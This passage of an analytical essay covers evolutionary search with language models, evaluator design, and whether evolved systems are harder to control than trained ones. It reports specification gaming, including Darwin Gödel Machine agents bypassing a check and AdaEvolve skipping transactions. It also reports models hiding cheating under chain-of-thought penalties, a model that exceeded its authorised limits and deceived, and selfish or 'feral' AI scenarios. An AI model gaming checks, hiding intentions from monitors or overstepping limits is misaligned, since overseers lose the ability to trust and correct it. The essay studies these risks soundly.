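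The study mostly compares evolutionary strategies with one another and includes repeated sampling only as a reference line, so despite its title, it doesn't settle whether evolution is an illusion. But it weakens many published claims that one system beats another. For example, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system outperformed both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems at matched budgets. The test is fair at that budget, but the order could change at a different one.

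### Newer systems

In the basic loop, the model writes a whole candidate in one reply without running anything. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an agent in charge of each island. The agent works in one long conversation and can run its own experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring.

One of Peng and colleagues' tasks was bin packing, where a program must put items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. The official test items were hidden, so an agent had to make up its own items, see where the program wasted space, and revise it. They compared their system, AgenticEvolve, with OpenEvolve and with a version of AgenticEvolve that couldn't run experiments. AgenticEvolve produced the best programs on average in both of their design tasks with all three language models they tried. It also matched the others' results with far fewer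 official evaluations, at a comparable cost.

The comparison shows that experiments help. It can't show whether evolution helps, because the version without experiments still had the archive and the islands. Peng and colleagues cite other results suggesting that the model's work on each candidate matters a good deal. For example, a system called Vesper did better at a fixed number of tokens when it reasoned longer about fewer candidates.

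Organon gives the agent even more control. The agent begins with an ordinary evolutionary search but can rewrite how it chooses parents, what it remembers and how it directs its helpers. If most attempts go into one family of programs that has stopped improving, the agent can build a tool to measure this and then change its selection rule. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Organon* that the system did best on all ten tasks of ALE-Bench Lite, the same set of optimization problems on which simple sampling had beaten ShinkaEvolve. Its average score was 20.5% higher than EvoX's.

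However, Organon measures its budget in attempts, and each attempt is a development task that the agent hands to a helper. One attempt can therefore use much more computation than a single reply from a model. Matching the number of attempts doesn't match the computation used, so the 20.5% doesn't resolve the objection from Gideoni and colleagues.

Some systems also train the model during the search, using reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, replaced this training with written notes about what had worked and failed. The notes gave better results than training on all five mathematical tasks and took about 83% to 85% less computation, although the scores for training came from earlier papers. On the second autocorrelation inequality, a model with only 8 billion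 weights reached 0.945 without notes or training, well above AlphaEvolve's 0.8962. This is further evidence that the setup of a search can matter more than the strength of the model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The programs in these systems usually solve a problem outside AI, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents that rewrite their own code. Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, is a co-author. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on programming tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to prove that a change will help.

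It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The DGM picks a parent from its archive of agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The DGM tests the new agent on programming tasks. It keeps the agent if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

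The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to:

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of tasks that the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the DGM is more likely to pick the weaker but less explored agent. An agent that solves 20% and has no children still gets 0.05.

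After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full Polyglot test, the best agent scored only 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. A search that picks the agent with the highest score on a small sample will tend to pick one that was partly lucky.

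Many of the changes were practical. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, while later ones could replace a single line. Some later agents attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. Evolved agents may therefore use more computation per task, and part of the gain could come from repeated sampling. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the first agent would have performed with the same number of attempts.

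They did remove parts of the DGM to see what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) gained 30 points on SWE-bench, 11 of them because better agents also became better at changing agents. A search in which the first agent did all the rewriting gained the other 19. The archive of earlier agents matters more, mainly because it lets the search return to a good agent after a bad change. Keeping weaker agents as possible parents adds about ten more points. Three runs of the complete DGM on Polyglot varied by only a few points, so differences of this size are probably real.

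The improvements transferred unevenly to other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench, it scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19% in the original agent. But on Polyglot, the agent that had evolved there with o3-mini raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Changes made for one model may do little for another that doesn't have the same weaknesses.

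The DGM never changes the weights of its language models. It also keeps the archive, the rule for picking parents, the tests and the instructions to o1 as people wrote them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could one day rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this out because of the computation it would take. Even without it, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

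Later systems have changed some of the fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by a whole branch of its family tree, not just by its own score. Hyperagents goes further and makes the modification procedure editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### From programs to models

Automated search has also found new ways for models to learn. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for an update rule, which determines how an agent changes after each experience. They trained many agents in many environments and adjusted the rule so that the agents learned better. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on Atari games and did well on tests not used in the search.

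This result is stronger than that of Co-Reyes and colleagues, whose evolutionary search mostly rediscovered a known method. It also counts against Byrnes's expectation that people would keep writing the learning algorithm themselves. But Oh and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the rule, so the result isn't a success for evolution. The rule controls only how an agent updates, and people still designed the networks and the environments.

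AI companies report much broader automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. In the same month OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Both accounts come from the companies themselves and describe research agents in general, not evolutionary search.

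*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from an outside test, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

These two cases don't contradict Anthropic's figure, because an agent can lead much of the work in a project whose question and standards came from someone else. Two cases are a very small sample, but they suggest that the agents were better at engineering than at judging what makes a good result. Evolutionary search can't easily supply that judgement, because it needs an evaluator that already has it.

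### The need for a good evaluator

All these searches depend on scoring many candidates cheaply. A computer can check a circle packing almost instantly, so Gideoni and colleagues spent most of the $20 in their tests on writing programs. Testing one scaffold for an agent typically costs $1 to $10, so testing 800 costs $800 to $8,000. If each candidate were a new way to train a model and needed a $100,000 training run, the same search would cost $80 million. Researchers can test on small models first, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

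Scores that take little compute to measure can also be too noisy. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design scaffolds for questions from a school mathematics competition, and tested each scaffold three times on every question. Their figures imply that a score measured this way has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If a search tests 50 equally good scaffolds and picks the one with the highest score, its choice depends only on luck, and that score will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, too high.

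Something like this seems to have happened. The chosen scaffolds lost more than 10 points on new questions, while simple majority voting lost only about 5, and every evolved or sampled scaffold scored below majority voting. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising scaffolds with more repetitions, independent sampling found one that did about as well as majority voting with ten answers. Reducing every candidate's standard deviation to half a point would have cost more than 20 times as much as the usual test.

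An evaluator can also score solutions precisely but incorrectly. If the circle-packing evaluator didn't check for overlaps, the best answer would be 26 circles of radius 0.5 on top of one another, with radii summing to 13. Oved and colleagues found a real case in a task where programs schedule 100 database transactions so that the last one finishes as early as possible. The score is 10^6 / (1 + finishing time), and the evaluator didn't check that a schedule included every transaction.

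AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. It scored 21,277, while the best program from EvoX, which scheduled all of them, scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program scored 4,973 by dropping about 45 transactions from one of the three test workloads. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds found the extreme shortcut, so a researcher who ran one seed would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, and one who ran three seeds a 15% chance. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to expose a bad evaluator, but also more likely to return a useless program with an excellent score. (Such specification gaming matters for control as well as for performance.)

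Writing a good evaluator takes skilled labour. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only by looking at early results. The problem remains even in formal mathematics, because Lean can check a proof very reliably but can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original English one. FormalEvolve relies on another language model to judge that.

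Evolutionary search guided by language models therefore works best on problems like packing circles or speeding up a program, where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. AI research includes some problems of this kind, such as finding the routine that made Gemini's training faster. For the open-ended questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the evaluators were the researchers who had written the papers, and they couldn't have read hundreds of candidates.

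## Whether evolved systems are harder to control than trained ones

Nobody can read hundreds of candidates during a search, but people could still study the winner before using it. Jurvetson argued in his MIT Technology Review essay that this would be very hard. He called the problem "subsystem inscrutability", meaning that engineers can't improve one part of an evolved system, or reuse it elsewhere, without a serious effort to work out how the parts fit together. He also thought this effort wouldn't get easier with practice, because taking apart one evolved program teaches people little about evolved programs in general.

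His claim is mainly about inspection. It leaves open whether people can predict what an evolved system will do, correct it or trace its faults, and the two most famous examples differ on these points.

### Hillis's sorting programs and Thompson's circuit

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For example, a network can sort three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. For 16 numbers, the shortest network anyone had designed had 60 steps, and Hillis's search found one with 61.

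In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis said that he could see every line of his evolved programs but couldn't explain why they sorted numbers perfectly. He wanted an explanation in terms of causes and effects, and he suspected that no such explanation exists for some programs.

An engineer can still predict exactly what a sorting network will do. According to a theorem, a network that correctly sorts every possible list of 0s and 1s will sort any list of numbers. With 16 positions there are 2^16, or 65,536, such lists, which a computer can test almost instantly. If the network gets one wrong, the engineer can follow that list through the steps and see where a number went to the wrong place. The repair may take some trial and error, but the same test shows whether it worked. Hillis's programs are therefore hard to understand by inspection,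 but engineers can predict, test and correct what they do. Few systems can be tested this completely. Nobody could test a chatbot on every possible conversation, for example.

The circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in 1996 is a harder case. Its task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells of a chip whose wiring a computer can change. Thompson scored each design by running it on the real chip. The winner worked very well, although it had no clock, which an engineer would normally use to measure time. Thompson had the complete wiring diagram and found that only about a third of the cells mattered. A few of those had no connection that could carry a signal to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he disabled them.

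The design also worked less well when Thompson loaded it into a different part of the same chip, because it relied on physical quirks of the cells on which it had evolved. Nobody could have predicted this from the circuit diagram, which doesn't show those quirks. In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained much, but not all, of the circuit's behaviour. Correcting the dependence on one chip was easier than explaining it. Thompson later tested candidates on several chips at different temperatures, so that a design relying on one chip's quirks would get a low score.

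### Specification gaming

Thompson's circuit at least did what he wanted on the chip where he tested it. Sometimes a search finds a candidate that scores well in a way the evaluator's designers did not intend, which is called specification gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories of surprises in evolutionary experiments, many of which involve specification gaming.

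In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored each one by its average speed over ten seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some did somersaults to get further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. In another experiment, a system called GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg passed them with a program that always returned an empty list.

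The most worrying example comes from Charles Ofria, who tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs random, as they were in the normal environment. The next survivors did the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, which let them pass the test by chance and copy faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds down each family line and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

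Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions, so their collection doesn't show how often gaming happens. Gaming also happens without evolution. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a language model for short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes led to gaming, but the evolution strategy did not.

A more recent case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. Zhang and colleagues used it to try to fix a fault in which a language model claims to have run a tool that it never ran. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it had bypassed the check without fixing the fault. Another agent did reduce the fault but scored 1.67, so choosing by score alone would have favoured the wrong agent. However, the system records every change, so Zhang and colleagues could trace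 the false success to a single modification. They also found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see the checking code while modifying themselves.

Hillis made an evaluator stricter by evolving the test lists together with the sorting programs, favouring lists that a program failed to sort. He recalled that the programs became much better as a result. But this method changes only the tests, not how the output is scored. If the evaluator checked only that the output was in order, a program that returned an empty list would still pass every test.

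### Trained networks are opaque too

Hillis doesn't think opacity is unique to evolved systems. In the Web of Stories interview, he said that people would struggle to explain how a neural network recognises any particular object. He also pointed out that biologists know every connection between the few hundred neurons of a roundworm and still can't explain how its nervous system works.

This is the main reply to Jurvetson's claim. Gradient descent is also a search, and it also produces a large collection of numbers that nobody wrote. A fair comparison has to separate evolved weights from evolved source code, because people can do very different things with them:

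| | Trained weights | Evolved weights | Evolved source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people choose | Architecture, data and a smooth measure of error | The evaluator, the kinds of mutation and often the architecture | The evaluator, the starting program and the model that writes the edits |
| What people can read afterwards | Weights and activity; for language models, written reasoning | The same | Every line and the history of edits |
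| How people can correct it | More training, or a new model | More search or training, or a new model | Change a line, or go back to an earlier version |

The first two columns differ mainly in what people choose. Evolutionary search needs no gradient, so designers can reward the result they care about, which makes control easier if the score is good.

Evolved weights may even be easier to interpret than trained ones. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that takes the position of a point and returns its colour. The site showed 15 pictures at a time and bred the next 15 from the ones the visitor picked. One visitor bred a picture of a skull this way. Kumar and colleagues then gave random weights to a network with an equivalent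 layout and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

The two skulls look identical. Each neuron's response across all the points also forms a picture, so Kumar and colleagues could see what every neuron does. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape and to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one particular weight opens or closes the mouth without affecting the rest of the skull. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the picture meaninglessly. An engineer could therefore widen the mouth cleanly in the evolved network but not in the trained one.

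This is the opposite of what Jurvetson's claim would lead people to expect, but the networks are tiny and the comparison changes several things at once. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and chose by eye, and the networks grew from smaller ones. Any of these differences could explain the tidy structure. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards a single fixed goal would often produce a tangle too. Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson had found something similar in 2013, when small networks they evolved to recognise patterns came out tangled unless the score included a penalty for each connection. Using evolution is therefore not enough to get separable parts, though people can select for them.

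Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models contain similar tangles. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, in all three trials. That suggests the model didn't have one general method for adding, though wrong answers alone can't show how its weights are organised. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, which could mean that the tangle has gone or that it no longer affects the answers people check.

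There is no reason to expect language models fine-tuned with evolution strategies to have tidier internal structure, because they got most of that structure from pretraining by gradient descent. The random drift that Hoy and colleagues measured may also make it harder to trace what fine-tuning did, since anyone comparing the weights before and after would have to find a small useful change among many useless ones.

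### Inspecting and monitoring trained models in 2026

How opaque a system is depends partly on the tools for studying it, and interpretability researchers have built better ones. They can now identify many of the concepts a language model represents and follow parts of some calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply instead described the school method of carrying the one. They judged that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

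A quarter of prompts is a substantial share, but it isn't enough to certify a model. To know that a model will never deceive its users, researchers have to rule out a mechanism that may be anywhere in billions of weights and may rarely be active. Interpretability methods in 2026 can find some mechanisms but can't show that there are no others. Kumar and colleagues add that researchers often study single neurons or small groups, and so may miss disorder in the network as a whole.

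Developers also read what a model writes as it works on a problem. If an agent writes "the tests are too hard, so I'll change them", a person or another model can stop it. This takes much less work than examining weights, and evolved programs like Hillis's produce no comparable record. But the addition example shows that a model's account of its own work can be wrong. Training can also easily undermine the method. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Ofria's programs changed in much the same way, because in both cases selection acted against visible signs of the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

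OpenAI has since reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, was less monitorable. This counts against the hope that models would become easier to oversee as they became more capable. It matters especially because reading models' reasoning has partly made up for the weakness of interpretability.

Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, and there were also problems with deception. OpenAI had a great deal of money and full access to the weights, and was training a single model, but it still got behaviour it didn't want. Designing the training procedure evidently didn't give OpenAI the predictability that Jurvetson associated with design.

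The case is more encouraging about stopping a system, since OpenAI found the problems before the public release and held the model back. It's less clear how well OpenAI could correct them. The company later released GPT-6.2 Astra, but a new version doesn't by itself show that the company understood the old fault. And because nobody has evolved a model of similar ability from scratch, we can't tell from this case whether an evolved one would have been better or worse.

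### When people can read evolved code

Systems like AlphaEvolve avoid part of this problem because they produce ordinary source code. Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for its data centres over one trained with deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour. In this comparison, the evolved system was easier to control than the trained one.

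A programmer can read a rule in the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, predict its effects and remove it, which nobody can do with a rule that exists only as a pattern in a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues print two versions of a file-editing tool that the system wrote. One replaces a passage only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error. The other blocks an edit if the new text is less than 30% similar to the old. A programmer who reads this second rule can predict, without running the code, that it will sometimes block a legitimate rewrite. The programmer can then delete the rule, run the tests again, and restore the rule if the result is worse.

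Readable code can still be hard to understand. Hillis could read every line of his evolved sorting programs but could not understand how they worked, even though they were short. Evolved programs also tend to collect useless steps, because harmless steps don't lower a program's score unless the evaluator penalises length. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce internal logic too complex for people to follow. Their reported experiments ran for at most 150 iterations, so they are a poor guide to what ten thousand would produce.

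Reading the code also fails to predict a system's behaviour when that behaviour depends on something outside the code. Thompson's circuit depended on the physics of one chip. An agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on a language model, so its code shows which tools the model can use and when it can retry, but not how it will use them. If the model is deceptive, a programmer could approve every line of the code around it and still miss the problem.

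An evolutionary search that produces 800 programs may produce one worth using, and a careful engineer can review one program. But if the system keeps rewriting itself while in use, the engineer would have to review every change. A company in a hurry would probably give that job to another model, and then the review would depend on weights that people can't read.

For these reasons Zhang and colleagues, besides reading the code, ran agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of changes so that they could undo them. These measures limit the damage from code that nobody understands yet, and they would work just as well for a trained model.

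### Does selection favour selfish systems?

The selection discussed so far is a deliberate part of making a system. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will also act on AI systems after people have made them, whether they were evolved or trained. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

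By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether intended or not. Male lions, for example, often kill other males' cubs. They needn't plan to spread their genes, but the behaviour leads to more cubs of their own.

Hendrycks takes the conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some must spread more than others. AI systems can easily meet all three, since companies adapt them for different jobs, build new ones from old ones, and copy products that sell well. If one company tells its agents not to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options and may make more money, so other companies copy them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also published in 2023, counts it as selfish behaviour if AIs help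 people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. They say he uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but his prediction of selfishness needs a narrower one, in which nobody chooses which traits to favour.

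They think AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. They don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. They accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal.

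I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it assumes that breeders can see the trait they want to remove.

Deception in a language model may be harder to see than aggression in a dog. The weaker people's tools for inspection and monitoring are, the less their selection of models resembles a breeder's selection of dogs.

In considering this objection, Boudry and Friederich note that breeders got the crops they wanted without knowing how genes worked, although a potato variety sometimes turned out poisonous. They add that a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also know of no compelling reason to expect each generation to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and responding, which would have to happen for the process to count as Darwinian.

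Ofria's experiment is a small example of roughly this process. None of his programs intended anything, and he was selecting against faster copying, but the survivors copied faster and passed his test anyway. The match is imperfect because his programs copied themselves, so blind selection favored speed the whole time he was trying to breed against it.

Some invented numbers show how the two pressures compare. Suppose that half of a large population of agents break rules when it pays, and that companies therefore make 1.1 copies of each rule-breaker for every copy of an honest agent. After ten rounds of copying, 72% of the agents would be rule-breakers. If inspectors caught and deleted 20% of the rule-breakers in each round, the share would instead fall to 22%. In general, rule-breakers become rarer if:

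*a*(1 − *d*) < 1

Here *a* is the copying advantage of rule-breakers and *d* is the share of them that people catch and remove in each round. If the advantage is 1.1, catching a tenth is enough, but if it is 2, people would have to catch more than half.

Hendrycks expects *a* to be high because competition rewards agents with fewer constraints. Boudry and Friederich think that customers, regulators and liability laws can bring it below 1, as they did for unsafe airlines. *d* depends on whether people can detect the behaviour and are willing to give up a profitable system when they do. It may also fall over time, because companies go on copying the rule-breakers that inspectors miss. If AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for computing power without anyone's approval, *d* could fall almost to zero. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that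 it would be a grave danger.

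## The argument for many specialised systems

Hendrycks sees a large population of competing AI systems as a danger. Other researchers expect general AI to consist of such a population, because a group can have abilities that none of its members has. The idea began as a theory of the human mind, long before language models existed.

### Minsky's Society of Mind

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which is intelligent. He called them agents, but they are far simpler than the AI agents companies sell today, so "parts" is a less confusing word.

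His best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. A part called Builder starts the job, but it relies on other parts to find a block, pick it up and put it on top. Those rely in turn on parts for seeing, grasping and letting go. No single part can build a tower. If one could, Minsky's theory would explain nothing, because someone would still have to explain how that part worked.

Minsky also thought that children grow more intelligent partly by managing their existing abilities better. If someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, young children usually think there is now more water. They can already see that the new glass is taller and thinner, and that nobody added water. In Minsky's account, older children have gained a manager that ignores height and width when they conflict and relies on the fact that nobody added water.

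Minsky's idea shows how a whole could be intelligent without any intelligent part, but it doesn't favour many separate systems over one. A large neural network also fits the description, since each of its neurons only does simple arithmetic. To use the idea against a single general model, one needs a further reason why the parts should be separate systems.

### Comprehensive AI Services

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, looked for that reason in how people develop technology. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a mind that pursues its own goals. He expects a growing collection of services instead, each of which performs some kind of task. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. His argument has four premises:

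1. AI systems are products of research and development. People choose what to build, then train, test and release it.
2. The tasks are bounded. A translation service, for example, has finished its job when it delivers the translation.
3. Automated research and development can improve the services without any agent that improves itself.
4. General capability can therefore belong to the whole collection. If the collection can perform any task, or develop a new service that can, no single member has to be general.

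Suppose a museum wants to date pottery from photographs and no existing service can do it. One service turns the request into a specification, a second gathers photographs of pottery whose age is known, a third trains a model on them, and a fourth tests the model on pieces that weren't in the training data. The museum now has a model that can date its pottery, and none of the four services has changed. If developers use the same process to make a better training service, the next request will be easier to meet.

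The first premise is hard to dispute, but research and development can also produce one very general system, so the argument for many systems depends on the other three premises.

### Bounded tasks and the pull towards agents

Gwern Branwen had already challenged the second premise in a 2016 essay on why tools tend to become agents. He argued that agents have an economic advantage because a system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it. A trader who approves every purchase by hand will lose to a program that buys within milliseconds. He also argued that agents learn better, because a system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think gets more useful information than one that is limited to what people give it.

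Later events support Branwen's argument. Companies now sell agents that edit files, run tests and browse the web. In the bin-packing experiments by Peng and colleagues, agents that could run their own experiments wrote better programs than agents that couldn't.

However, Drexler doesn't exclude agents, which he treats as one class of product among the services. An agent that has an hour to fix a software bug is still doing a bounded task. Branwen's argument is therefore a good reason not to expect only passive tools, but it counts against CAIS only if people also give agents tasks without clear limits. For example, "make my company grow" has no end, and almost any action could be relevant to it.

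Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI systems. Such decisions are usually slow, so a manager has time to choose among plans that AI systems have prepared. This is plausible for a decision such as whether to build a factory, but less so when a retailer's rivals let AI systems change prices, suppliers and advertising every hour. Each change is small, but together they amount to a strategy, and no manager could review them all in time.

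### Improvement without a self-improving agent

The third premise is a response to a scenario in which one AI rewrites its own code, becomes better at rewriting it, and soon becomes far more capable than everyone else. Drexler replies that the techniques needed for this would first speed up ordinary research and development, so the world would already have very capable services by the time anyone could build such an agent.

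The record so far partly fits Drexler's account. AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training slightly faster without changing the Gemini models that wrote the improvements. Claude leads some of Anthropic's research, which produces new models without altering the one that does the work. But Drexler expected diverse, specialised tools to automate research, whereas Anthropic relies on one general model for much of it. AI can therefore improve without modifying itself even when a single general system does the research.

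The economist Robin Hanson has asked how uneven, or "lumpy", progress in AI would have to be for one system to dominate. Suppose capability grows about 147-fold through a thousand improvements of 0.5% each. A company that keeps ten of them secret leads its rivals by only 5%. If seven doublings produce most of the same growth, a company that keeps one secret is twice as capable as its rivals. Hanson thinks AI is much more like the first case. He points out that a few papers get most of the citations in every academic field, and that the pattern is similar across fields, which suggests that AI research isn't unusually lumpy.

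Hanson's argument supports Drexler, because if progress comes through small improvements, there is room for many suppliers. But citations are only a rough guide to practical gains, and a single development can change how every later system is made.

### One base model for many services

Developers now adapt one base model cheaply to each job. In 2019 it was natural to assume that each service would need its own model, trained for one task.

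An invented example illustrates how much this matters. Suppose there are a thousand tasks, and training a specialist from scratch costs $100 million per task, or $100 billion in total. A company could instead spend $10 billion on a base model and $1 million adapting it to each task, or $11 billion in total. With $10 billion, the company could train specialists for a hundred tasks or build a base model that isn't yet adapted to any. With $11 billion, it could cover 110 tasks with specialists or all thousand by adapting the base model.

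This weakens Hanson's picture as well as Drexler's, because most of the progress in the example comes from one large investment. It also means only a few companies can afford to compete at the top, but it doesn't mean one company must win. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have matching scores on Epoch AI's index, so at least two companies have reached the same level.

Drexler returned to his model in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He still thought it described the world well, but accepted that language models had turned out very differently from what he expected. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, but one general technology was now translating, summarising and writing code. He had also argued that a single general agent would be more complicated than a collection of services. He conceded that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not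 decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

Drexler's main reply was that general ability makes specialisation easier, and that a specialised version can be cheaper and more reliable at its job. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than a well-organised group of agents with narrower roles.

This is a reasonable defence of services as a description of what companies sell. But it leaves a much weaker case for specialists as a route to capability, because a thousand services adapted from one base model get most of their ability from the same training run.

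### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In a newer version of the argument, the agents may share a base model, and the focus is on how they work together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose the "patchwork AGI hypothesis" that general capability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Such a group could resemble a company, whose members work towards a common aim, or a market, where prices coordinate agents that each pursue their own aims.

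Their starting point is that AI abilities are uneven. A model may solve a problem that needs a doctorate and then fail at something easy. Agents also differ in their tools and scaffolds, so one agent may be able to do what another can't. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
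3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce a report that no member could produce alone. But the agents differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give one agent a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code. The example would be more convincing if something prevented this. A hospital's agent, for instance, may have access to patient records that the law forbids it to share, so an outside agent would have to send it questions. Tomašev and colleagues do appeal to dispersed knowledge in their economic argument, which would remain a reason for having many agents even if one model were better than all the others.

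Single agents have also improved since the paper first appeared. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could handle only software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that the length of task an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time is at least 16 hours. Long tasks are therefore a weaker reason than they were in 2025 to expect capable AI to come first from a group of agents.

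#### The economic case

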